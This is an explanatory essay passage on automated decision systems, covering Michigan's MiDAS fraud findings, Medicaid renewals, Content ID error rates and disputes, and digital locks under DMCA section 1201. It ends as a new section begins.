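Collection could continue even after a prompt appeal. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency billed Grant Bauserman US$19,910 in December 2014. He challenged the bill on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It finally read the information he had sent, declared its decisions "null and void" that September and returned the money.

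The appeals system had not stopped the automatic fraud findings. According to a 2021 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director switched them off in August 2015 after employees told her that the computer system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor told her the next month that an automated system could not lawfully make such findings. She disputed this, although she had already turned the feature off. Michigan later passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy.

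The court cases had mixed results. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that Bauserman and others could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a settlement that October, and a judge gave the US$20 million deal final approval in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 plaintiffs (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024), a small fraction of the people the system had wrongly accused.

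In Cahoo's separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before the agency took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a process was inadequate. The court was assessing the procedures available to those four people, who had several on paper. The agency's own figures suggest that the procedures worked less well for everyone else.

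### Medicaid renewals: testing the household instead of the person

In 2023, a coding error caused many American children to lose their health insurance. During the pandemic, states had mostly kept people on Medicaid without rechecking their eligibility. When the checks resumed, federal rules required states to test each person's eligibility using data they already held, and to send a form only to people whose eligibility the data could not confirm.

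Many state systems instead checked eligibility for the household as a whole. Children can qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents, so a state's data might show that a six-year-old still qualified but her mother might not. A correctly designed system would renew the child's coverage and send the mother a form. The faulty systems sent a form covering both of them, and if nobody returned it, both lost their insurance.

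In August 2023, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told every state to check for the problem. About 30 states, including the District of Columbia, had it, and in September the agency announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage.

This correction was much better than Australia's because a regulator identified the faulty rule and required states to restore insurance to everyone affected, without waiting for each family to appeal. A family could still have missed medical treatment while it was uninsured.

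### The Dutch scandal: when the law itself is rigid

Software caused less of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Robodebt, though the two are often cited together as examples of automation going wrong. Parents received payments toward childcare and had to account for the costs later. The tax authority treated their entitlement as all or nothing. If a parent could not prove she had paid her own small share, she could lose the entire year's benefit, so a shortfall of a few hundred euros could lead to a bill for €10,000 or more.

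Officials read the law this way, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

Software did affect which families came under suspicion, because the tax authority used a risk model to select applications for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. But even if applications had been chosen at random, officials would still have made a parent with a missing receipt repay everything. Fixing that required changing the all-or-nothing rule or how the courts interpreted it.

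Robodebt was the reverse of the Dutch case. Australia's statute protected people with irregular earnings by assessing each fortnight separately, but the system did not apply that rule. Fixing the software would therefore address the problem in Australia but not in the Netherlands.

### Newer systems with old problems

Australia has since had trouble with another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions, and they can eventually lose their benefit. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel someone's payment, but the system kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that this had happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

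That is a tiny number compared with Robodebt, but the cancellations continued for about a year after the Royal Commission reported. Caseworkers can apply a new law as soon as they hear about it, whereas an automated system keeps applying the old one until someone reprograms it.

American states are now building systems to enforce work requirements for Medicaid. A 2025 federal law generally requires states that extended Medicaid to more low-income adults to begin these checks by January 2027. Many of those adults will have to show that they work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month, or that they qualify for an exemption.

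States are supposed to use existing data where they can and then ask the person for evidence. This is better than assuming a discrepancy proves a violation, but anyone missed by the data still has to respond or lose coverage. Payroll records may show a worker's wages but not her hours, and they are unlikely to show that she cares for a disabled parent. One exemption is for people who are "medically frail", which is partly a matter of judgment.

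Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018. At first, people could report their hours only online. More than 18,000 people lost Medicaid within months, and a federal court stopped the requirement in 2019. The new systems could do better with more complete data and easier ways to respond. A state could test this before cancelling anyone's insurance by running its system on a sample of people and interviewing those it would have removed.

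### Don't caseworkers make mistakes too?

Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and often. The US food stamp programme, now called SNAP, had a payment error rate of 10.9% in the 2024 fiscal year. The rate combines overpayments, which made up most of it, with underpayments. It includes mistakes by applicants as well as staff, and staff already use computers to calculate benefits, so it does not measure human error alone. Still, a fair assessment of an automated system should compare it with real offices, which make mistakes.

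Michigan's review offers a more direct comparison. Human involvement seems to have helped, but a 44% reversal rate is still dreadful. The comparison is imperfect because the investigators may have received different kinds of cases and could use the same logic trees as the computer.

A program's errors are also distributed differently from caseworkers' errors. If caseworkers decide the cases of 100,000 people in the same unusual situation, with an independent 5% chance of error in each case, about 5,000 people will receive the wrong decision. If a single program decides all the cases, with a 5% chance that its programmers misread the rule, the expected number of errors is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

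A person who receives a wrong decision from a caseworker may know someone in the same position who received the right one, or may get a better answer from a different member of staff. When a program makes the same mistake in every case, there is no correct decision to compare it with. But caseworkers are not fully independent, since they share training and manuals. The Dutch officials, for example, all applied the same harsh rule without a computer making them do so.

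An error shared across many cases is easier to repair once somebody has found it, as the Medicaid renewals showed. But finding it is hard when that is left to the people it harms, because they have to receive the notice, understand how the agency reached its result, locate old records and object before the deadline. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt. People who objected anyway might get their own debts corrected, and the best-informed critics then dropped out.

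An agency that relies on complaints may also mistake silence for agreement. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, silence even counted against people. Michigan reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed only after it had switched off automatic findings. SNAP's error rate does not depend on complaints, because state reviewers check a random sample of cases.

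## How accurate are automated content filters, and who corrects their mistakes?

YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, made about 2.5 billion claims against videos in 2025, and uploaders disputed 0.51% of them. This low dispute rate does not show that the filter is accurate, because people may not contest wrong decisions. Few people appealed Michigan's fraud findings, for example, and most of the unappealed findings were overturned on review.

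### How Content ID works

A record label or film studio gives YouTube a copy of a song or film, called a reference file, and lists the countries where it owns the rights. Software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact description of features that survive copying. A pirate who adds a watermark or noise changes the file but leaves most of those features in place. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) reports that Echoprint, an open-source system for music, uses the relative timing of beat-like sounds, and describes YouTube's Content ID as a similar technology.

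Content ID compares every new upload with the references and also scans older videos. The rights holder chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, "monetise" it by taking the advertising revenue, or track how many people watch it. YouTube applies that choice before it publishes the video, though uploaders get a warning and can cut the claimed material first.

Few rights holders can use YouTube's Content ID. In 2025, 7,626 had access and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube keeps the number low partly because one bad reference file can produce thousands of wrong claims.

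### Why a match is not an infringement

Content ID may correctly identify a 20-second film clip in a critic's ten-minute review and still produce a false positive, because copyright law often allows critics to quote. A fingerprint can show that two recordings share material, but not who owns the material, whether the copyright has expired or whether the uploader has permission, such as a licence to use a beat.

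YouTube says in *Dispute a Content ID claim* that it doesn't know who has a licence and can't determine what counts as fair use. It tries to avoid some of these problems by restricting what may go into a reference file. *Content eligible for Content ID* excludes public domain footage, material that the claimant has licensed non-exclusively, clips used under fair use, and sound effects.

These restrictions depend on claimants following them or on YouTube noticing when they don't. A news channel once included NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover in a reference file and ended up making claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. The fingerprinting had matched the videos correctly, since they all contained the same footage.

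Claimants can also deliberately exploit the fact that a match doesn't prove ownership. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes claims made that year against videos by Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. The claimant had uploaded videos through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID, and never made them public. YouTube then told Campbell that she was sharing revenue with the "copyright owners" of the music in her own video. Campbell owned her recordings, though the songs themselves were in the public domain.

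Vydia's founder thought the claimant had probably noticed that Campbell's recordings weren't in the fingerprint databases and registered them first. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. The claimant used the filter to take someone else's money, whereas most circumvention involves getting past a filter.

### How an uploader challenges a claim

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, and the claimant has 30 days to respond. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to respond. To reject the appeal, the claimant must file a formal copyright removal request. A valid request takes the video down and puts a "strike" on the uploader's channel, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of the channel.

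After YouTube removes a video, the uploader can send a counter notification, a legal request to restore it. If YouTube accepts the request, the claimant has ten business days to show that it has started legal action.

| Uploader's step | Who must respond | Time allowed | If there is no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Claimant | 30 days | The claim expires |
| Appeal | Claimant | 7 days | The claim expires |
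| Counter notification | Claimant, by starting legal action | 10 business days | YouTube restores the video |

The claimant's response time alone can total about seven weeks. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains that when a claim blocks a video, the uploader may be able to skip the dispute and appeal directly. That cuts the total to about three weeks, which is still a long delay for a review of a newly released film.

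At both early stages of YouTube's dispute process, the claimant judges its own claim. YouTube reasonably says that it can't decide who owns what, but the claimant has a stake in the outcome. The deadlines help the uploader because a claimant that ignores a challenge loses, whereas under Robodebt and MiDAS the accused person lost by not responding.

An uploader who is slow to dispute a claim can lose money even if she wins. If she disputes it within five days, YouTube holds all the advertising revenue from the day of the claim until the dispute is resolved. If she waits longer, it holds only what the video earns from the date of her dispute, according to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*. A video about a news event may have earned most of its money by then.

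YouTube has published figures for July to December 2023 that show how few people reach the later stages.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the claimant rejected | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals after a rejected dispute | 84,665 |
| Appeals that skipped the dispute | 94,343 |
| Counter notifications | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders whose disputes failed did not appeal. Some had presumably realised that the claimant was right, and others may have decided that a video wasn't worth the risk of a strike. In that period, 54% of all appeals succeeded, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

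A successful dispute removes one claim from one video but leaves the reference file in place. A separate YouTube team looks for faulty files using automated checks and manual review. It asks the rights holder to review a suspicious file and removes the file if nobody replies. Removing the file also releases every claim based on it, including those that no uploader had challenged. This process is the best part of the correction system and resembles the repair of the Medicaid coding error.

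### What the dispute figures measure

Uploaders won 67.42% of the 12,840,608 Content ID claims they disputed in 2025, or about 8.66 million. That is 0.35% of all claims, but it isn't Content ID's error rate because it covers only successful disputes.

YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it expire, according to its *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). Most of the 8.66 million claims counted this way were probably wrong, since a claimant can reinstate a claim without going to court. But the count isn't a safe minimum for the number of wrong claims, because a studio might abandon a valid claim if the video had only forty viewers or an employee was on holiday. It also can't be used as the error rate, because it leaves out wrong claims that nobody disputed and wrong claims that the claimant refused to drop.

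The undisputed claims matter much more because there were 2.49 billion of them. If 1% were wrong, there would be about 25 million errors, nearly three times the number of disputes that uploaders won, compared with about 250,000 if 0.01% were wrong. The dispute rate is compatible with either error rate.

Uploaders may not dispute a claim for many reasons. The simplest is that the claim is correct, as a great many probably are. But an uploader may also not know that the law allows quotation, or may earn so little from a video that losing the revenue makes no difference. Someone whose video YouTube has blocked can cut out the claimed clip and upload a worse version instead. EFF, an American digital rights group, adds that video makers can't leave in protest because they have nowhere else to go.

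Error statistics miss some of the effects of filters. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We learn through mistakes*, interviewed social media creators. Most censored themselves, avoided certain content or adjusted their work before posting it. The interviewees feared punishment and felt unable to use the appeal processes. If a critic leaves out a lawful clip for this reason, there is no claim to count as a false positive.

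When YouTube first released such figures in 2021, Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took them as evidence that "overblocking is real". Overblocking does seem to exist, since claimants were giving up on a large number of claims, but the figures don't establish how common it is. Vydia's founder said that only 0.02% of the company's 6 million claims (about 1,200) had been found invalid, and called this "amazing" by industry standards. That figure doesn't establish how common mistakes are either, because it leaves out invalid claims that nobody found.

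Manual claims are not clearly more accurate than automated ones. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims made through Content ID and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The higher rate may mean that people make more mistakes than the software, or that they handle the harder cases that it missed.

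### Testing the filter with known videos

A better way to measure errors is to upload videos whose legal status the tester already knows. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand videos, which they kept private. They reported that Content ID's rates of over-enforcement (flagging videos it should have left alone) and under-enforcement were both 45%.

These numbers are bad, but the researchers call the matching technology advanced and attribute the wrong claims to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no right to. Major labels also used Content ID more effectively than independent ones, so it protected their music better. The researchers trace these imbalances mainly to YouTube's decisions about who gets access. They also found that the system didn't account for regional differences in copyright protection.

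The 45% figure can't be applied directly to YouTube's 2.5 billion claims. It comes from the researchers' test videos, and ordinary uploads probably contain a different mix of works. It also measures the share of lawful videos that a filter flags, rather than the share of its flags that are wrong. These two rates can be very different because the second depends on how many uploads are unlawful.

### How a filter can be 99% accurate and usually wrong

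Suppose people upload a million videos, of which 100 are unlawful. A filter catches 90% of the unlawful videos and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The filter makes the right decision on 99% of uploads, but over 99% of the videos it blocks are lawful. It blocks 90% of unlawful videos and only 1% of lawful ones, but there are so many more lawful videos that they make up nearly everything it blocks. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a filter that blocked nothing would make the right decision 99.99% of the time.

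For even half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could block at most about one in every 11,000 lawful videos. Having people review every blocked video would help, but they would have to watch 10,089 videos to find 90 unlawful ones and might start clicking "lawful" without paying much attention.

If 100,000 of the million uploads are unlawful, the same filter correctly blocks 90,000 videos and wrongly blocks 9,000, so about 91% of its blocks are right.

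Content ID is probably closer to this second case when it looks for a new hit song, because many people upload hits without permission and few other recordings match one by accident. It is likely to do worse with old folk tunes and NASA videos, which anyone may use. A single accuracy figure for the whole system would not show that difference.

### What rights holders gain

Rights holders have a strong case for automated filtering. By 2022, people were uploading about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to *Great Disappearance Acts* (2026), and no record label could watch all of it. Without a filter, a label would have to find each copy of a song, send a notice, and repeat the process whenever somebody reposted it.

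By December 2024, YouTube had also paid rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. In 2025, rights holders chose to monetise over 90% of claims instead of blocking or tracking the videos. Writing for YouTube, Diab (2026) says in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the system turned one of the music industry's biggest worries into "a new way to get paid".

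Many uploaders benefit as well, because they can keep videos online that a stricter system would remove, such as a holiday video set to a famous song. In *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, Grosse Ruse-Khan treats this shift from blocking to monetisation as a change in what automated enforcement does. A mistaken monetisation claim takes the uploader's income but leaves the video online. The typical false positive is therefore less harmful than the term "upload filter" suggests, although the remaining claims, fewer than 10%, could still number in the hundreds of millions.

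Rights holders also complain that the filter misses too much. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised clips with over 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it opened in cinemas. A YouTube spokesperson responded that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, but that figure doesn't show how many infringing videos it missed.

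Giving more people access would help independent musicians such as Campbell protect their recordings, but it would also let in more people like the one who claimed hers. YouTube's removal form, which anyone can use, is the target of attempted abuse at more than ten times the rate of its other removal tools. YouTube could perhaps reduce this conflict by letting anyone register a recording to defend it against claims, while letting only a smaller group make claims.

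### Takedown notices sent by software

Somebody has to supply a reference file before a filter can match anything. The older method, notice and takedown, requires a rights holder to identify each offending page or video and ask the platform to remove it. American law has encouraged platforms to comply since 1998 by protecting those that do from liability for what their users post. Rights holders soon began using software to send notices too, although the procedure seems to put a person in charge of each decision. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield documented questionable notices in the 2010s.

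TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google processed about 250,000 notices a year fifteen years ago, and that in 2025 rights holders asked it to remove more than 5 billion web addresses from its search results. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, submitted over 3.2 billion of those addresses.

| Google's response in 2025 | Approximate share of addresses |
|---|---|
| Removed from search results | 54% |
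| Not in the search index | 35% |
| Already reported | 8% |
| No action | 3% |

Like YouTube's dispute figure, the 3% is not an error rate. It includes requests to remove Wikipedia entries, newspaper articles and government websites. Google usually notices such mistakes when the site is well known, but is more likely to miss them when it is obscure.

Google blacklists reported addresses that are not yet in its index so that they won't appear in search results later. It had more than 1.7 billion such addresses reported to it in 2025. Some are mirror sites that the reporting software predicted or found before Google did. Notice and takedown began as enforcement after the fact, but here it prevents a page from ever appearing in the results. The owner of a lawful page blacklisted this way would not be alerted by a drop in visitors, because the page would never have had any from Google.

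Link-Busters has a good record, which the base-rate calculation helps explain. It mostly reports pirate libraries, where nearly everything is infringing. A bot that searched the whole web for book titles would also find reviews, library catalogues and shops.

People sometimes lie in the copyright notices they send to YouTube. The company's reviewers judged that over 6% of the removal requests made through its public form in 2025 probably rested on false claims of ownership. Some senders want to remove a competitor's videos, and others want to hide criticism. Those who want to hide criticism are using copyright law in place of defamation law, so they don't have to prove that anything is false. This is function creep caused by the system's users, without any decision by its owner.

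In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, Gault (2026) reported in November that a company founded the year before had claimed a musician's five-year-old recording. The headline complaint was "I can't get in touch with a human being." The musician, Samantha Shokin, had recorded a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). YouTube restored the video after the claim was withdrawn. The recording was older than the company, so comparing the dates would have given a reviewer good reason to question the claim.

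### What European law requires of a filter

European platforms used to have less reason to filter. Brieske and Peukert explain in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* that under earlier EU rules, a platform was generally not directly liable for its users' infringing uploads unless it had actively contributed to them. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive now makes services such as YouTube liable for unlicensed uploads unless they have made "best efforts" to get permission and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. They must also act quickly on notices and try to stop the same work from being uploaded again.

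The article doesn't explicitly require filters, but a platform with millions of uploads can hardly comply without them. It also forbids platforms from preventing lawful uploads, including quotations, criticism and parodies. Users must have a way to complain, and a human must review any decision to block or remove their work. *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) describes the EU as both making platforms filter and trying to limit the risks of filtering.

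Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to strike down the filtering duty as a violation of free expression. In April 2022 the court refused but interpreted the duty narrowly. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would need to make an independent legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

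This test is hard for fingerprint matching to meet, because it can't recognise a quotation. *Great Disappearance Acts* concluded in 2026 that filters still could not take copyright exceptions into account meaningfully. A platform can satisfy the court by blocking only obvious cases, such as a whole film, and leaving doubtful ones online until a person has reviewed them. This lets more infringing uploads through in order to avoid blocking lawful ones.

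Germany tried to write this compromise into rules that software can apply. Its 2021 law on platforms presumes that certain short, non-commercial uses are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of a film or a song, if the user combines them with other material. Users can also flag longer extracts as permitted. The 15-second threshold is crude, since a 10-second clip may infringe copyright and a 20-second one may be a lawful quotation. But it only determines whether a video stays up during a dispute, and a crude rule is much better suited to that than to settling whether the use is lawful.

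Outsiders have trouble checking how platforms behave under these laws. *Copyright moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) examines 83,676 videos in Germany and France. YouTube attributed many removals to "unknown reasons" or account deletion, and the paper argues that these were often indirectly related to copyright. If so, YouTube's stated reasons understate how much copyright enforcement removes.

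Newer AI models could help apply part of the court's test. A model that analyses video might detect that a critic is mocking a film scene rather than just reposting it. But the video would not show whether she had bought a licence, and a court might reach a different conclusion about the mockery.

### From recordings to faces and voices

YouTube has begun to use a similar process for AI imitations of people. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company put claims about a person's likeness in the same menu as Content ID claims, with four categories of dispute. In December, YouTube began to introduce a tool that scans for AI-generated singing that imitates a participating artist's voice. The artist then decides whether to request removal, so a person reviews the match before anything happens to the video.

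The voice tool openly extends the idea behind Content ID and is probably useful, but its task is harder. Content ID looks for a recording that someone has supplied. The voice tool has to recognise an imitation of a singer in a song the singer may never have performed, and somebody must then decide whether it is a deception, a tribute or a joke. A mistake may also do the uploader more harm. Most Content ID claims leave the video online and redirect its revenue, whereas likeness claims offer no share of revenue, so the video either stays up or comes down.

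## Do digital locks stop copying, and what else do they stop?

A digital lock works on the buyer's device, before a copied film can reach a site such as YouTube, where Content ID might catch it. A publisher typically encrypts a film, song or program so that nobody can use it without a key. It licenses the key only to companies whose players enforce its conditions, such as a ban on copying or a 48-hour limit on a rented film. These locks have delayed copying, sometimes long enough to be worth a lot of money, but they have rarely prevented it when many people wanted the work. They have also blocked things that copyright law allows, such as quoting a film in a documentary or repairing a hospital scanner.

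### A lock that comes with its key

Encryption works well when two people want to keep a secret from a third. A shopper and her bank both hold keys, and a thief listening to the connection does not. With a digital lock, the person who needs the key may also be the person the lock is meant to stop. Someone who buys a DVD has to be able to watch it, so her player must contain a key, but the studio also wants to stop her from copying the disc. She owns the player and can spend as long as she likes searching it for the key.

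A stronger cipher wouldn't stop copying, because the player has to decrypt the film before anyone can watch it. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two colleagues pointed out that a US$100 video card could record cable and satellite programmes after the subscriber's equipment had unlocked them. All four worked at Microsoft, which was developing its own digital locks.

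The film industry's lock for DVDs, the Content Scramble System, was vulnerable because every licensed player held a key, and every disc carried data that any of those keys could open. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption, after getting a key from a software player where it was poorly hidden. The industry could stop using that key on future discs but couldn't change the discs already sold, and the cipher was so weak that other programmers soon worked out more keys.

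Biddle and colleagues describe such schemes as "break-once, break everywhere", because a method that defeats one player defeats all of them. A designer can give each device different secrets, so that an attacker has to start again with the next one. But someone who has defeated a single player can still share the film.

### Why one unlocked copy can be enough

The paper's main argument rests on three assumptions: some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, people will copy things they want if they can, and fast connections link those people. If all three hold, one person's unlocked copy can reach everyone through what the paper calls the "darknet", which includes everything from friends swapping discs to file-sharing programs.

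A digital lock can stop 99.999% of buyers from copying a film and still fail to prevent unlocked copies. Suppose a million people buy the film, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting an unlocked copy. On average ten will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. For even a 50% chance that nobody succeeds, the studio would have to reduce each buyer's chance to about 1 in 1.4 million. This calculation treats the buyers as independent, which is a simplification because they all face the same lock.

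One person who unlocks a film can supply copies to millions of people who have no technical skill, whereas a driver who disables a speed limiter makes only one car faster. The share of customers that a digital lock stops is therefore a poor measure of how much copying it prevents.

Biddle and colleagues limit the argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. Copies also have to reach other people, and in 2002 Biddle and colleagues considered legal action the most powerful threat to file sharing. Courts had effectively closed the music-sharing service Napster because its users depended on a central index that a judge could order the company to police. The paper predicted that people would move to systems without a central index, or share within groups of friends where they would be hard to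 observe.

It also discussed a way to enforce copyright after someone infringes it. A seller can hide a different mark in each buyer's copy, let the buyer use it freely, and trace it back to her if it turns up online. This leaves a professor free to cut out a clip for a class. But several buyers could combine their copies to damage the marks, individually marked copies cost more to distribute, and the detection method could sometimes identify the wrong person.

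### What a few weeks' delay is worth

A publisher might reply that a lock can be useful even if people eventually break it. If a game earns most of its money soon after release, delaying the first unlocked copy by a month may be enough. Some customers may never look for an unlocked copy if paying is easier. Biddle and colleagues themselves considered the DVD lock a huge commercial success, although people had broken it. An industry can therefore prosper with a broken lock, but people may have bought DVDs because they were cheap and convenient, regardless of the lock.

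Better evidence comes from Denuvo, a commercial lock for PC games. Crackers, the people who remove such locks, defeat it within days for some games and months for others. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate how much revenue publishers lose. His study covered 86 games released between 2014 and 2022 on Steam, the main online shop for PC games. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, a crack in the first week reduced revenue by about 20%, and one after six weeks reduced it by 5%.

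Under these estimates, a game that would have earned $10 million loses $2 million if someone cracks it in the first week and $500,000 if that happens after six weeks. The delay is worth $1.5 million, so a publisher could sensibly pay for a lock it expects to fail.

The exact figures call for caution because Volckmann estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. The method also relies on randomness in when cracks appear, according to the abstract quoted by TweakTown. If crackers start with the games they expect to be most popular, the comparison could be misleading. Because every game in the study used Denuvo, the results also don't count customers who refuse to buy locked games. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, describes research suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it.

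Still, the study is good evidence that a lock can protect early sales. The one-copy argument is only that a copy will escape eventually, so the study doesn't contradict it. Games may also be an unusually favourable case for locks. Biddle and colleagues thought it was easier to tie a program to one computer than to protect a film or song, because the program only has to resist tampering, while a lock on a film or song must also hide secrets such as keys. But they added that people had broken every software copy-protection system by then.

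The benefit also runs out quickly. heise online's *Games* reports that after 12 weeks, most games earned so little that it made practically no difference whether their locks still worked. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the locks at little cost. American law does not require them to, and it protects the lock for as long as copyright protects the work, which is usually 95 years from publication for a game made by a company's employees.

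### The Sony rootkit

In 2005 a lock on music CDs made customers' computers less secure. Ordinary CD players can't decrypt anything, so the record company Sony BMG had to leave the music unencrypted. It added a program called XCP to some of its discs. When a customer used one of these discs on a Windows computer, XCP installed itself and then interfered with copying. It was hidden by a rootkit, software that conceals files and running programs from the computer's owner.

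Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert, found the rootkit on his own computer and published his discovery that October. XCP hid any file whose name began with a particular prefix, including unrelated files. Attackers soon used the prefix to hide malicious programs, and some players of the online game *World of Warcraft* used it to hide cheating software. Sony BMG offered an online tool for removing XCP, but the first version left a worse security hole that could let any website run programs on the customer's computer. The company eventually recalled the discs, after selling about two million.

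Some of this was carelessness, since nothing required XCP to hide other people's files. But a lock that has to resist a computer's owner must do some of what malicious software does, such as hide its workings and prevent the owner from removing it. This put people who had bought the music at risk, while those who had downloaded illegal copies had no disc and therefore no rootkit. XCP didn't prevent such copies either, because anyone could copy the CD on a computer where the program wasn't running.

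The law made the problem harder to report. Alex Halderman, then a graduate student at Princeton, had found security flaws in the company's copy-protection software, but he delayed publishing for several weeks to consult lawyers because he was worried about section 1201 of the US Copyright Act.

### Breaking a lock for a lawful purpose

Section 1201, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools for breaking either these locks or locks that prevent copying.

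Breaking an access lock is a separate violation from infringing copyright. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026) gives the example of a bootlegger who violates both rules by copying DVDs to sell. A film professor who breaks the same lock to show her students a short clip may violate section 1201 even though the copying is fair use. The lock can't distinguish her from the bootlegger, because they differ only in what they plan to do with the film.

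She is also more likely to be deterred than the bootlegger, who is already breaking the law and can download an unlocked copy. She may need a university lawyer's approval. A lock can therefore stop many lawful uses by careful people even when it no longer keeps out pirates.

Congress knew that the ban would affect lawful uses. It wrote permanent exceptions, each with its own conditions, for activities such as security testing, encryption research and some reverse engineering, but no general exception for fair use.

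Rights holders have a good argument for the ban on tools, which is that it keeps easy copying away from many customers. In 2009, ten years after DeCSS, a federal court stopped RealNetworks from selling RealDVD, a program that let customers copy their DVDs to a hard drive. Many customers would have bought such a program from a shop but never searched for one of the free programs that already did this. The ruling can't have mattered much to pirates, who could use the free programs. It also blocked a fairly cautious product, since RealDVD put its own lock on each copy to stop customers from sharing it.

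Locks also make some useful sales possible. A studio can hardly rent out a film for a few dollars if every customer can keep it. The United States had signed a 1996 copyright treaty that required some legal protection for digital locks, so Congress could not have left publishers to rely on technology alone.

### From films to printers and tractors

Section 1201 covers locks on any copyrighted work, including computer programs. A manufacturer that puts software in a tractor and locks it can therefore use a law intended for films and music to control who repairs the tractor. A new part may not work until the manufacturer's technician has approved it with the right software. The manufacturer, not a legislature, decided that only those technicians may fit the part, but section 1201 can make it unlawful to get round the lock that enforces this rule.

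In an early case from 2002, the printer company Lexmark sued Static Control, whose chips bypassed a digital lock so that other companies' toner cartridges would work in Lexmark printers. A court ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2004, partly because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could already read the program that the lock supposedly protected.

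That year another appeals court rejected a similar claim about garage door remotes, saying that section 1201 applied only when breaking the lock had some connection to copyright infringement. A third appeals court disagreed with that interpretation in 2010, so repairers can't safely assume that the courts will protect them just because they aren't copying anything for sale.

The exemptions people have needed show the range of locked products. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists temporary exemptions for software in farm machinery, boats, consumer devices, commercial kitchen equipment and medical devices. Another exemption lets owners of 3D printers use materials from other suppliers. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* reports that nobody objected when Weinberg requested its renewal again this year.

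This function creep needed no new legislation, because manufacturers brought more products under section 1201 by putting software in them. Companies have also tried to use the section to control information on the open web. *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (Stoltz, 2026) criticises a lawsuit by the discussion site Reddit against the AI search company Perplexity and SerpApi, which collects search results automatically. Stoltz works for EFF, which campaigns against such uses of the law. Stoltz argues that they threaten research and journalism as well as AI companies.

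Manufacturers have reasons for locking software besides selling repairs. Carmakers, for example, worry that owners will disable emissions controls, and a badly repaired medical scanner could injure a patient. But other laws already deal with emissions and medical safety, and the agencies that enforce them have more relevant expertise than the Copyright Office.

### Asking permission every three years

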